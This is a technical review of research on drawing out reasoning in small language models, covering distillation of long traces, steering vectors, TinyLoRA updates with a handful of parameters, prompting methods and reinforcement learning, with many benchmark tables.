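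An example from Luo and colleagues shows how checking can fail. The original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly calculated (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60 as 11,440 in a few lines. After training on 8,000 traces, the model wrote more than 5,000 tokens and answered 11,430. It had split 59 into 50 and 9, then added 50 to 11,250 and got 11,290 instead of 11,300. Each time it rechecked the sum, it split 59 the same way and repeated the mistake. It also tried adding the last three numbers first, which could have exposed the error, but it made a new mistake and rejected that method.

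The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work many times, sometimes with a different method, and got the right answer. More training apparently improved the checks without reducing their number.

The calculation is too simple to describe real reasoning closely. Many sentences in a long trace only restate something, and a mistake does no harm if the model later corrects it. Breaking a hard step into easy ones can also raise p. Still, the calculation may help explain why long traces can help large models and hurt small ones. A large model probably makes fewer mistakes per step and catches more of them, so it benefits from longer reasoning sooner.

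### Answers that never finish

A simpler explanation for some of the loss may be that an answer usually counts as wrong if it reaches the token limit before giving a result.

The best evidence on this comes from *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, which trained three Instruct models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to between 1,015 and 2,261 MATH problems. The solutions came from three pairs of teachers. In each pair, a reasoning model wrote long solutions and an ordinary Instruct model wrote short ones to the same problems. The students attempted 200 of the MATH-500 problems with a limit of 7,680 tokens, or 3,840 for one student with a smaller context window.

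| Average over all students and teacher pairs | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9% | 813 |
| After short solutions | 24.3% | 1,218 |
| After long solutions | 13.9% | 4,820 |

Student models trained on long solutions hit the length limit in 51% to 87% of their answers, depending on the student and teacher. Their answers averaged 2,800 to 7,000 tokens, compared with 2,100 to 3,100 for the training solutions, so the students hadn't simply copied the length of their examples. Between 14% and 80% of the answers ended up repeating themselves.

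Unfinished answers explain most of the accuracy gap between students trained on long solutions and those trained on short ones. Among completed answers, students trained on long solutions were more accurate in eight of the nine student-teacher pairs, but they completed fewer problems, and those problems were easier.

A higher token limit would help with answers that are merely slow, but not with endless loops. Cutting the reasoning off at about 1,100 tokens and forcing the students to answer raised accuracy only from 13.9% to 16.0%. Their way of reasoning seldom led to an answer in the space available, so they were not finding the solution early and then abandoning it.

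Changing the trained weights worked much better. The students had been trained with LoRA, and those whose teachers reasoned at length shared a few directions in the updates to their add-on matrices. Removing these directions stopped the students from reflecting, shortened their answers to about 1,100 tokens, and raised accuracy to 24.7%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 47.6%.

So training on long solutions had not destroyed the students' earlier ability. But the shared directions accounted for 47% to 72% of the total update, and for two of the three teacher pairs the edit is indistinguishable from undoing most of the training. No version of the edit beat the untrained students' average on MATH-500.

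It is unclear how much of the larger models' losses came from unfinished answers. Luo and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens and Xu and colleagues at 32,000, but neither paper reports how many answers reached the limit. An answer stuck in a loop would reach either one. But the answer in the arithmetic example above did finish, so running out of tokens isn't the only way these models fail.

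### Too many updates, or an unfamiliar style?

Earlier experiments on MATH problems suggested that students lose more when training updates their weights more often. The number of updates can't explain the recovery that Luo and colleagues observed. They made fewer passes over the larger sets and used larger batches, so every run had between 3,000 and 4,000 updates.

Batch size also affects how noisy the updates are. Each update averaged over 8 examples for the smallest set and 128 for the two largest, at the same learning rate. The noisier updates from small batches could do more damage, so some of the recovery may come from larger batches rather than more data. Training on the 8,000-trace set in batches of 128 would help separate the two effects, although it would also cut the number of updates to 250.

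The student may also learn less well from writing that differs from its own. If so, even short solutions by another model should do some harm. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, accuracy fell by 2.6 points after training on short solutions and by 13.0 points after training on long ones. An unfamiliar style could explain the smaller loss. It could perhaps also explain some of the larger one, because a reflective monologue is even less like an Instruct model's usual writing.

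Ma and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also suggest that length isn't the only thing that matters. They trained the model on different kinds of solutions to the same GSM8K training problems, one kind at a time. Some solutions were written by humans, and others came from a model made by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary model, which produces solutions of intermediate length.

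| Training solutions | Average length (tokens) | GSM8K accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9% |
| Human-written | 116 | 43.8% |
| Blended models, shortest | 280 | 57.0% |
| Blended models | 311 | 55.1% |
| Blended models | 387 | 56.5% |
| Blended models, longest | 497 | 52.5% |

The shortest solutions were the least useful, perhaps because the human writers had skipped steps that a small model needs. A separate run on solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview raised accuracy to 52.7%, so a 1B model can gain from a strong reasoner's traces. But GSM8K problems are easy, and the student's answers averaged 759 tokens after this training, much shorter than the answers in the studies where small models got worse.

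None of these experiments isolates the effect of style. A future experiment could do so by having the student model rewrite each long trace in its own words, keeping the length and reasoning the same, and then comparing the results of training on the original and rewritten traces.

### Why LIMO helped a larger model

Training on 8,000 traces harmed a 14B model in Luo and colleagues' study, but LIMO greatly improved a 32B model with only 800. Ma and colleagues also found a large gain when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO's examples. The number of AIME 2024 problems it solved rose from 4 to 15 out of 30.

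Phi-4-Mini, a small model, got worse after training on LIMO's carefully selected examples, so careful selection can't be the whole explanation. Selection may still matter for models large enough to benefit, since Luo and colleagues did not grade the quality of their traces.

The training settings also differed greatly. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Ma and colleagues did for LIMO, and their 8,000-trace run had about 4,000 updates, against about 190 in the original LIMO training. Such settings could have harmed even a fairly capable model. The 7B Qwen model may be an example. It lost accuracy after training on Luo and colleagues' 8,000 traces but apparently gained on AIME from the s1 traces. The comparison is loose because Luo and colleagues' average also includes two easier tests, where accuracy had further to fall.

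Size probably matters as well. In Luo and colleagues' study, all models trained on the same dataset had the same settings, and the larger Qwen models recovered with less data. A 32B model may need only a few hundred examples to reach the stage where its checks are useful, while a 1.5B model may need tens of thousands. However, the study did not separate the effects of size and prior knowledge.

The most informative missing experiment is to train Phi-4-Mini on LIMO's examples with several learning rates and numbers of updates. If every combination lowered the model's score, its limited capacity or prior knowledge would be a much more convincing explanation.

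### What the repair costs

Mix Distillation, which blends long and short traces, needs relatively little data, but in one re-examination most of its benefit came from the training settings. The repairs with stronger evidence use far more data.

Xu and colleagues turned the same Phi-4-Mini into a strong reasoner. They gathered problems from public and in-house datasets, used the existing reasoning traces where there were any, and had DeepSeek-R1 write about eight solutions to each remaining problem. This produced about 10 million solutions, 12,500 times as many as in LIMO. Training then had four stages:

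1. **Mid-training.** The model learned to predict the text of the correct solutions. Xu and colleagues found it best to keep adding data until scores on a validation set stopped improving.
2. **Fine-tuning.** A smaller selection covered many areas of mathematics at a high level of difficulty. The model now saw each solution separately, which taught it where to stop.
3. **Preference training.** Each example paired a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, and training made the correct one more likely relative to the other. This made use of wrong solutions that distillation normally discards.
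4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| After each stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Mid-training | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Preference training | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The first two stages account for 33 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME. Both train the model to reproduce long traces, as training on LIMO and s1K does. The kind of training that had harmed Phi-4-Mini therefore produced most of the model's improvement once there was enough varied data.

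The last stage also needed extra work. Training was unstable because correct answers to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens. On some hard problems, the model needed 128 attempts to produce one correct answer. Xu and colleagues kept problems whose answers had fairly uniform lengths, used equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts, and gradually reduced the randomness of sampling. In their tests, DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method, steadily lowered the model's AIME accuracy.

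DeepSeek had already shown that large-scale distillation can work in an even smaller model. Xu and colleagues report that a 1.5B Qwen model scored 83.9 on MATH-500 after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The gain was smaller than that score suggests, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already specialized for mathematics. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored roughly 65% to 69% on MATH-500 during their own training runs. Some of the test problems may also have been in the Qwen2.5-Math models' training data.

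At Mistral, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on long traces left their 3B model wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. They switched to logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher would write "wait" 30% of the time at some point, a single trace contains either "wait" or something else, but from the probabilities the student can learn how often to reconsider. This might explain why the method worked, though Liu and colleagues say only that it reduced the wordiness and made later reinforcement learning more stable, and they give no figures for the improvement.

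The whole process was far from cheap. Mistral made the 3B model by repeatedly shrinking a 24B model and retraining it, with 1 to 3 trillion tokens of training for the models in the family. Reinforcement learning followed, with answers of up to 80,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues compare the results with other recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
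|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 77.5 | 72.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9 | 69.7 | 60.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89.8 | 85.0 | 71.2 |

Liu and colleagues label these scores pass@16, but they are probably averages over 16 attempts. If one right answer in 16 were enough, random guessing would score 99% on GPQA. If they are averages, they can be compared with pass@1 scores. Ministral 3 3B's 77.5 on AIME 2024 is 20 points above Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's score. It is also higher than the 32B LIMO model's 63.3, although the test set-ups differ.

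### A limit of cost or of ability

LIMO and s1K fail on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters mainly because they provide too little training. Phi-4-Mini lost 14 points but later gained 23 with the same number of parameters. A model that size can therefore carry out long reasoning on competition problems, although a thousand traces did not teach it how.

Size still seems to affect how well a model can perform after training. Ministral 3 14B scored 12 to 13 points higher than the 3B version on the two AIME tests and 18 points higher on GPQA. The wider gap on GPQA fits the earlier evidence that smaller models store fewer facts, which reasoning practice can't replace.

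The 0.5B Qwen model is the best candidate for a true limit of ability, because it still scored below its starting point after fine-tuning on 220,000 traces. But Luo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems after different amounts of fine-tuning. The 0.5B model fine-tuned on 128,000 traces finished 13% above the baseline that had trained on no traces, while the version fine-tuned on 8,000 traces stayed below that baseline throughout. Enough fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning therefore overcame the damage even at this size, although the final scores remained low. The experiment did not include Gemma-3-1B, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would have repaired that model too.

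Cheap methods can work again once a model has had expensive training. Khan and colleagues limited reinforcement learning to one day on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about $7, and used it on DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already undergone large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9 to 40.0, and its AIME 2025 score from 17.7 to 28.1. Some of this gain may come from the model learning to fit its answers within the short training limit of 3,584 tokens, since they averaged about 3,150.

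The same treatment did not improve the AIME scores of two ordinary Instruct models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, although both improved on MATH-500. The AIME result needs checking because every AIME and AMC score for these two models after training is within 0.1 points of the score before, which is surprising for randomly sampled answers from different weights. The final test may have used the untrained weights by mistake.

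Success after extensive training also doesn't show that a model had the ability from the start. Xu and colleagues found that distillation greatly increased the share of AIME problems that Phi-4-Mini could solve within several attempts. They interpret this as adding knowledge to the model, which is reasonable given the millions of worked solutions used in training. Phi-4-Mini's failure after training on a thousand examples shows that it had little of this ability ready to bring out, but the repair shows that a small network can learn it.

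## Prompts, steering and very small weight updates

Fine-tuning on a thousand long traces can change every weight in a model and badly damage a small one. Prompts and steering leave the weights alone, and the smallest weight updates consist of only a few numbers. These methods can do less damage, but they also add less, so they depend more on what the model can already do. If so, a stronger starting model should need a smaller intervention.

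### Why small models now respond to prompts

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few examples with written-out reasoning steps in the prompt. This helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved about 57% of GSM8K problems with this method.

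Far smaller models now come close to PaLM's score. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 51.9% of GSM8K when prompted, with 1/360 as many parameters as PaLM. The most likely reason is pre-training data, which now contains far more mathematics and worked solutions, and perhaps some of the test problems.

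Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives before-and-after scores that show how much such data can matter. The base model has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Its pre-training ended with 280 billion tokens of reasoning traces and tool-use records. The comparison includes HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

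| Test | Before the reasoning stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, no examples in the prompt, pass@32 | 33.3 | 96.7 |
| HMMT February 2026, no examples, pass@32 | 24.3 | 96.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, no examples, pass@5 | 37.1 | 80.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, one worked example, pass@5 | 63.1 | 69.0 |
| MATH-500, long worked examples | 86.6 | 91.1 |

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the LiveCodeBench score by 26 points before the reasoning stage but lowered it by 12 points afterwards. Yandex found that examples can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems, which would explain the reversal. An example helps a model that has to be shown how to reason, but a model that already reasons at length may copy the example and stop too early.

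Other base models differ in the same way. On LiveCodeBench with a single attempt, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super scored 50.4 with an example and 34.7 without, while Yandex's model scored 50.5 with one and 60.4 without. The comparison is rough because only the tests without examples used random sampling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the largest model at 284 billion parameters, scored 80.7 on MATH-500 with long examples but stayed close to zero on the harder tests without them. Parameter count therefore doesn't determine how much prompting a current base model needs.

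When Yandex lengthened the worked solutions in its MATH-500 prompt, scores generally rose, though by different amounts in different models. Long traces can therefore help in a prompt, even though fine-tuning on them often harms small models. But the smallest open model in Yandex's main comparison has 35 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to those small models.

It is harder to say how much of the jump from the reasoning stage was new ability. Yandex gave the versions of its model with and without that stage the same supervised fine-tuning, then compared single attempts. The version with the stage led by 3.8 points on HMMT and 6.6 on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. Yandex takes these leads as a sign that the stage taught more than a format. But the gaps had been much larger before fine-tuning, at 73 and 46 points, although those figures count success in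 any of 32 or 8 attempts. Much of what the version without the stage lacked was probably the habit of reasoning at length without being shown how.

### Where elaborate prompting falls short

Most evidence on prompting comes from mathematics and programming. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate form of prompting on psychology experiments. At each step of working through a question, the model chooses one of four prompts inspired by brain networks and one of six based on a theory of human reasoning. It answers the two prompts separately, reads both results, and either gives a final answer or takes another step.

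The models were Qwen3 versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer directly or first reason at length in a "thinking" mode. NeuReasoner ran with thinking off. Javadov and colleagues write about eliciting reasoning from base models, but these models are post-trained. As with LIMO, post-training may therefore have supplied the abilities that the prompts bring out.

The three tasks below are a game of inflating a balloon without bursting it, a choice between slot machines whose payouts drift over time, and a task that rewards planning two steps ahead. A score of 0 corresponds to random choices and 1 to the human average.

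| Task | Condition | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Thinking off | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| | Thinking on | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Drifting slot machines | Thinking off | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| | Thinking on | 0.61 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Two-step planning | Thinking off | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
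| | Thinking on | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.26 |

Javadov and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't recover what the thinking mode can do on the first two tasks. That is true of the two larger models, but NeuReasoner still greatly improved every model on the slot machines. Its benefit on the balloon task shrank as the models got larger and had almost disappeared at 32B, while its benefit on two-step planning was by far the largest at 32B.

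A clearer failure is in directed exploration, the tendency to try an option because little is known about it. NeuReasoner raised the 8B model's score from 0.12 to 1.36. The 32B model strongly preferred options that had already done well, and its score only rose from −1.13 to −0.61, still worse than random. The same model scored 3.18 with thinking on, so it could evidently explore, but these prompts did not get it to.

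Many of these scores come from a single fitted statistic with no error estimate, so they are best treated as tentative. But extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. NeuReasoner makes 11 to 39 calls to the model per decision, and Javadov and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods that used as many calls, a majority vote over independent answers and repeated reconsideration. NeuReasoner did better than both on four of six tasks at 8B and on all six at 32B, although its lead on the balloon task was negligible.

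Competition mathematics shows the effect of model strength more plainly.

| Model and test | Thinking off | NeuReasoner | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 25.6 | 29.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 59.8 | 50.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC | 69.5 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 73.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

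(Three of the NeuReasoner scores, 50.4, 68.4 and 69.1, follow from reported differences.)

NeuReasoner made the 8B model worse on two of the three tests, and its gain on the third, AIME, was within the margin of error. The 32B model gained on all three, so the model size at which this method starts to help on competition mathematics is between 8B and 32B. The smaller model may struggle because each call receives only the question, a short instruction and at most one earlier step. The model has to write instructions that contain everything the next call needs, and a weaker model may leave something out.

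NeuReasoner could also run Python code on these tests, so the gains may not come from prompting alone. Its lead over the thinking mode at 32B is doubtful, because the 32B model with thinking on scored 11 points lower on AIME than the 8B model did.

### How steering works

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To make a steering vector, researchers can run the model on text that shows some behaviour, such as backtracking, and on text that doesn't, then subtract the average activations at one layer for the second set from those for the first. While the model writes an answer, they replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength. A small *α* may change nothing, and a large one can make the text incoherent.

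Steering makes most sense for behaviours that reasoning models show more often than ordinary ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models. The distilled models' answers were nearly twice as long, at 27.6 sentences on average, and contained more backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and testing of examples. Straightforward deduction made up a similar share of both groups' answers.

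Venhoff and colleagues asked whether such behaviours already exist in base models. They paired base models with reasoning models built on them and tried to raise the base model to the reasoning model's level:

1. **Find the behaviours.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote, then trained a small network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
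2. **Train the vectors.** They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and noted where the two would have chosen different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A second small network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. **Combine the models.** To answer a new question, both models run side by side. Where they agree on the next token, it stands. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model chooses the token with that category's vector added.

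### How much steering recovers at each size

In four pairs, the reasoning model came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. In four others, it was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of MATH problems.

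| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | MATH-500, base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
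| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |

Steering with vectors from the reinforcement learning models improved base models of every size, including the 0.5B model, so these results showed no minimum size for a gain. The smallest model recovered the largest share of its gap to the reinforcement learning model, but that gap was only 9 points on MATH-500. The 32B model recovered a smaller share but gained 21 points, the most of any model. A very small model may respond fully to steering and still have little ability for steering to bring out.

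Steering with vectors from the distilled models did not help the two smallest base models, but it closed about a fifth of the gap for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches ways of reasoning that small base models lack and larger ones already have in part. The evidence that size matters is weak, because one of the two small models specialises in mathematics and the other is the only Llama model. Still, the mathematics model had the highest MATH-500 score without steering in the table, so poor mathematics can't explain why steering failed on it.

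The two pairs with Qwen2.5-32B make a better comparison because they share a base model and have gaps of about the same size. Steering closed over three times as much of the gap for the model trained with reinforcement learning as for the distilled one. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also arise because distillation changes models in ways their vectors fail to capture.

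They also argue that steering can't just be giving the base model the answers, because it affects only 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement learning pairs. But in a 500-token answer, choosing which 50 tokens to steer and which of 15 vectors to use each time could convey more than 400 bits, and an AIME answer takes only 10. Their tests of removing parts of the method from the 1.5B and 32B pairs are stronger evidence. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Steering towards random categories closed only 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made both models worse than without steering.

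However, this form of steering needs a trained reasoning model at every step, both to decide when to intervene and to choose the behaviour. The result is good evidence that base models can carry out the steps of reasoning, but weaker evidence that a simple vector would make them reason well on their own.

### Training thirteen numbers

A steering vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 entries, and a set of 15 has about 23,000. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed a model's weights with far fewer trained numbers than that. Their method, TinyLoRA, shrinks LoRA in three steps:

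1. **Start from LoRA.** LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so that W′ = W + AB. Even at its smallest setting, this means about 3 million trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.
2. **Reuse the matrix's own directions.** An existing variant, LoRA-XS, breaks W down into its strongest directions with a standard technique (singular value decomposition). It keeps the top *r* of these, written UΣVᵀ, and trains only a small *r* × *r* matrix R that recombines them: W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. With *r* = 1, this leaves one trained number per matrix.
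3. **Share the numbers.** TinyLoRA replaces R with v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ, where the P matrices are random and stay fixed. Only the *u* numbers in v change during training, and many weight matrices can share the same v. If all of them do, a single trained number can adjust the whole model.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. They then trained models on about 8,500 hard competition problems:

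| Starting model | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 |
| | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 13.3 |
| | All (3.1 billion) | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 |
| | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 13.3 |
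| | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 20.0 |
| | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 26.7 |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 90.2 | 80.2 | 40.0 |

The 7B Instruct model came close to its fully trained AIME score with only 13 trained parameters, while the 3B model needed about 250. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 Instruct models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. They expect a handful of trained parameters to be enough to adapt models with trillions of parameters to many tasks.

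The untreated scores are uncertain, however. Morris and colleagues took the rows for no training and full training from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of base models, so these rows may not describe the Instruct models. Their own text reports 76% on GSM8K for the untreated 7B model, not 88.2%. In other studies, untreated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.2 on MATH-500 and 10.2 on AIME 2024. Compared with those scores, training 13 numbers added nothing on MATH-500 and about six points on AIME, which is fewer than two problems. The gain on GSM8K is more credible, but part of it may come from the model learning to format its answers as the grader requires.

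How small an update can be depends on more than model size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained nothing on MATH-500 from 196 trained numbers but 11 points from 392. It has as many parameters as the 7B Instruct model, but it appears to be a base model, and the extra numbers may teach it the form of an answer. Model family also matters. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

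### Why reinforcement learning needs a smaller update

Supervised fine-tuning helped much less with so few trained parameters. It raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 83% with 13 parameters and to 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

Morris and colleagues attribute this to what a model has to learn under each method. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and a tiny update is too small to store all of that. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information is whether each attempt succeeded. Four attempts at a problem therefore supply at most four bits, but all of them concern correctness. Accidental features of the wording appear in both right and wrong attempts, so their effects cancel out over many samples.

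The two training methods also use solutions from different sources. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, while the fine-tuned models apparently learned from GSM8K's reference solutions. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written solutions to those problems slightly lowered a small Llama model's score, even without a limit on the size of the update. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, adjusting the same 13 numbers, would show how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement learning itself.

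### Training a few random weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fine-tunes only randomly chosen weights and looks for the smallest number needed to reach a given level of performance. Training 10 to 100 weights can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one.

That is surprising, because one weight is a single entry in a single matrix, whereas each of TinyLoRA's numbers can adjust many matrices at once. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and half of the gap is a much easier target than the 95% that Morris and colleagues use. In their own experiments, supervised training of 13 numbers similarly gained 7 points, which is 37% of the 19 points that reinforcement learning gained with 120 numbers. Very small updates may therefore close part of the gap with either kind of training, and reinforcement learning may matter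 mainly for closing the rest.

Slightly larger updates seem to work much better. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which LoRA at its smallest setting recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

### Eight wrong sums

The superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest that a tiny update is enough because the model only has to learn a form. If so, examples with no correct content should work too. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a base model whose training data are public. The researchers wrote three-line examples, each with a simple addition question, one line of working and an answer. In half of the sets, every sum was wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They fine-tuned the model on between 8 and 256 of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning on all of GSM8K.

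| Preparation before reinforcement learning | GSM8K afterwards, pass@2 |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| GSM8K's own worked solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight examples with correct sums | 60.9 |
| Eight examples with wrong sums | 69.3 |

Without preparation, reinforcement learning may have achieved almost nothing. The model started with badly formatted answers and a pass@1 score of 22.0, which implies a pass@2 score between 22 and 39, depending on how its successes were spread across problems. When the model was first prepared with eight incorrect sums, the same training roughly doubled the final score, although the examples contained no useful mathematics.

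The experiment supports the conclusion that the form of the examples mattered much more than their content. It doesn't show that wrong sums are better than right ones. The 69.3 is the best result among six sets of wrong examples, and nearly all of the other sets, correct or not, also did better than the worked solutions. The exception is the set of eight correct sums, whose result may just be an unlucky run.

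A larger set of runs gave a similar result. The researchers inserted realistic errors into GSM8K's worked solutions in 360 different ways and fine-tuned the model on each version. The more examples they corrupted, the worse the fine-tuned models did, with average accuracy falling from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, even the worst model finished within two points of the one trained on correct solutions.

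These results qualify the claim by Morris and colleagues that tiny updates need large models. A 1B base model also responded to a tiny amount of preparation, but only because full-scale reinforcement learning followed. The eight examples made the model's attempts readable enough to earn rewards, and the later training produced the rest of the improvement. The study covers one model and one fairly easy benchmark, so it can't show whether a stronger base model would need less preparation or none.

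### Small updates that are expensive to find

By the usual definition, which looks at the size of the change, all of these methods count as cheap elicitation. The computation behind them can be considerable:

| Method | What the model receives | What it takes to find or use |
|---|---|---|
| NeuReasoner | Ten fixed prompts | 11 to 39 model calls per decision |
| Steering by Venhoff and colleagues | 5 to 15 vectors | A finished reasoning model that runs alongside |
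| TinyLoRA on GSM8K | 26 bytes | About 90,000 sampled solutions per training run |
| Wrong sums, then reinforcement learning | Eight short examples, then full training | 320,000 sampled solutions |

(The last two figures follow from the reported training settings.)

A single TinyLoRA run uses 90,000 solutions. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so finding the best 26 bytes took 21 runs and nearly 1.9 million solutions. LIMO is nearly the opposite, because its training took few updates but could change billions of weights.

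The size of an update is evidence about where an ability came from, because 26 bytes can't contain a method for solving word problems, however long the search for them took. The compute needed to find the update determines who can use the technique and whether it saves anything over ordinary training. TinyLoRA saves memory and makes it easy to store thousands of adapted versions of a model, but training still requires generating and grading as many solutions as ordinary reinforcement learning. Each solution also takes more compute to generate with a larger model, so a larger, stronger model may need a smaller update but more compute to find it.

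## Whether the model already solves the problem sometimes

A larger model, or one trained on more mathematics, writes correct solutions more often even before any method for drawing out reasoning is applied. Size and knowledge might therefore both matter because they raise coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to correct solutions. This would also help explain how reinforcement learning could improve a model so much by training only 13 parameters, since the training only has to make correct solutions more frequent in a model that already produces them sometimes.

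### How many attempts a success takes

If a model's success rate on a problem is p, its pass@n of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ reaches 95% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p when p is small.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training then favours attempts that scored above the group's average over those below it. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, they all score the same and the group provides no training signal.

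| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Chance of a success in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

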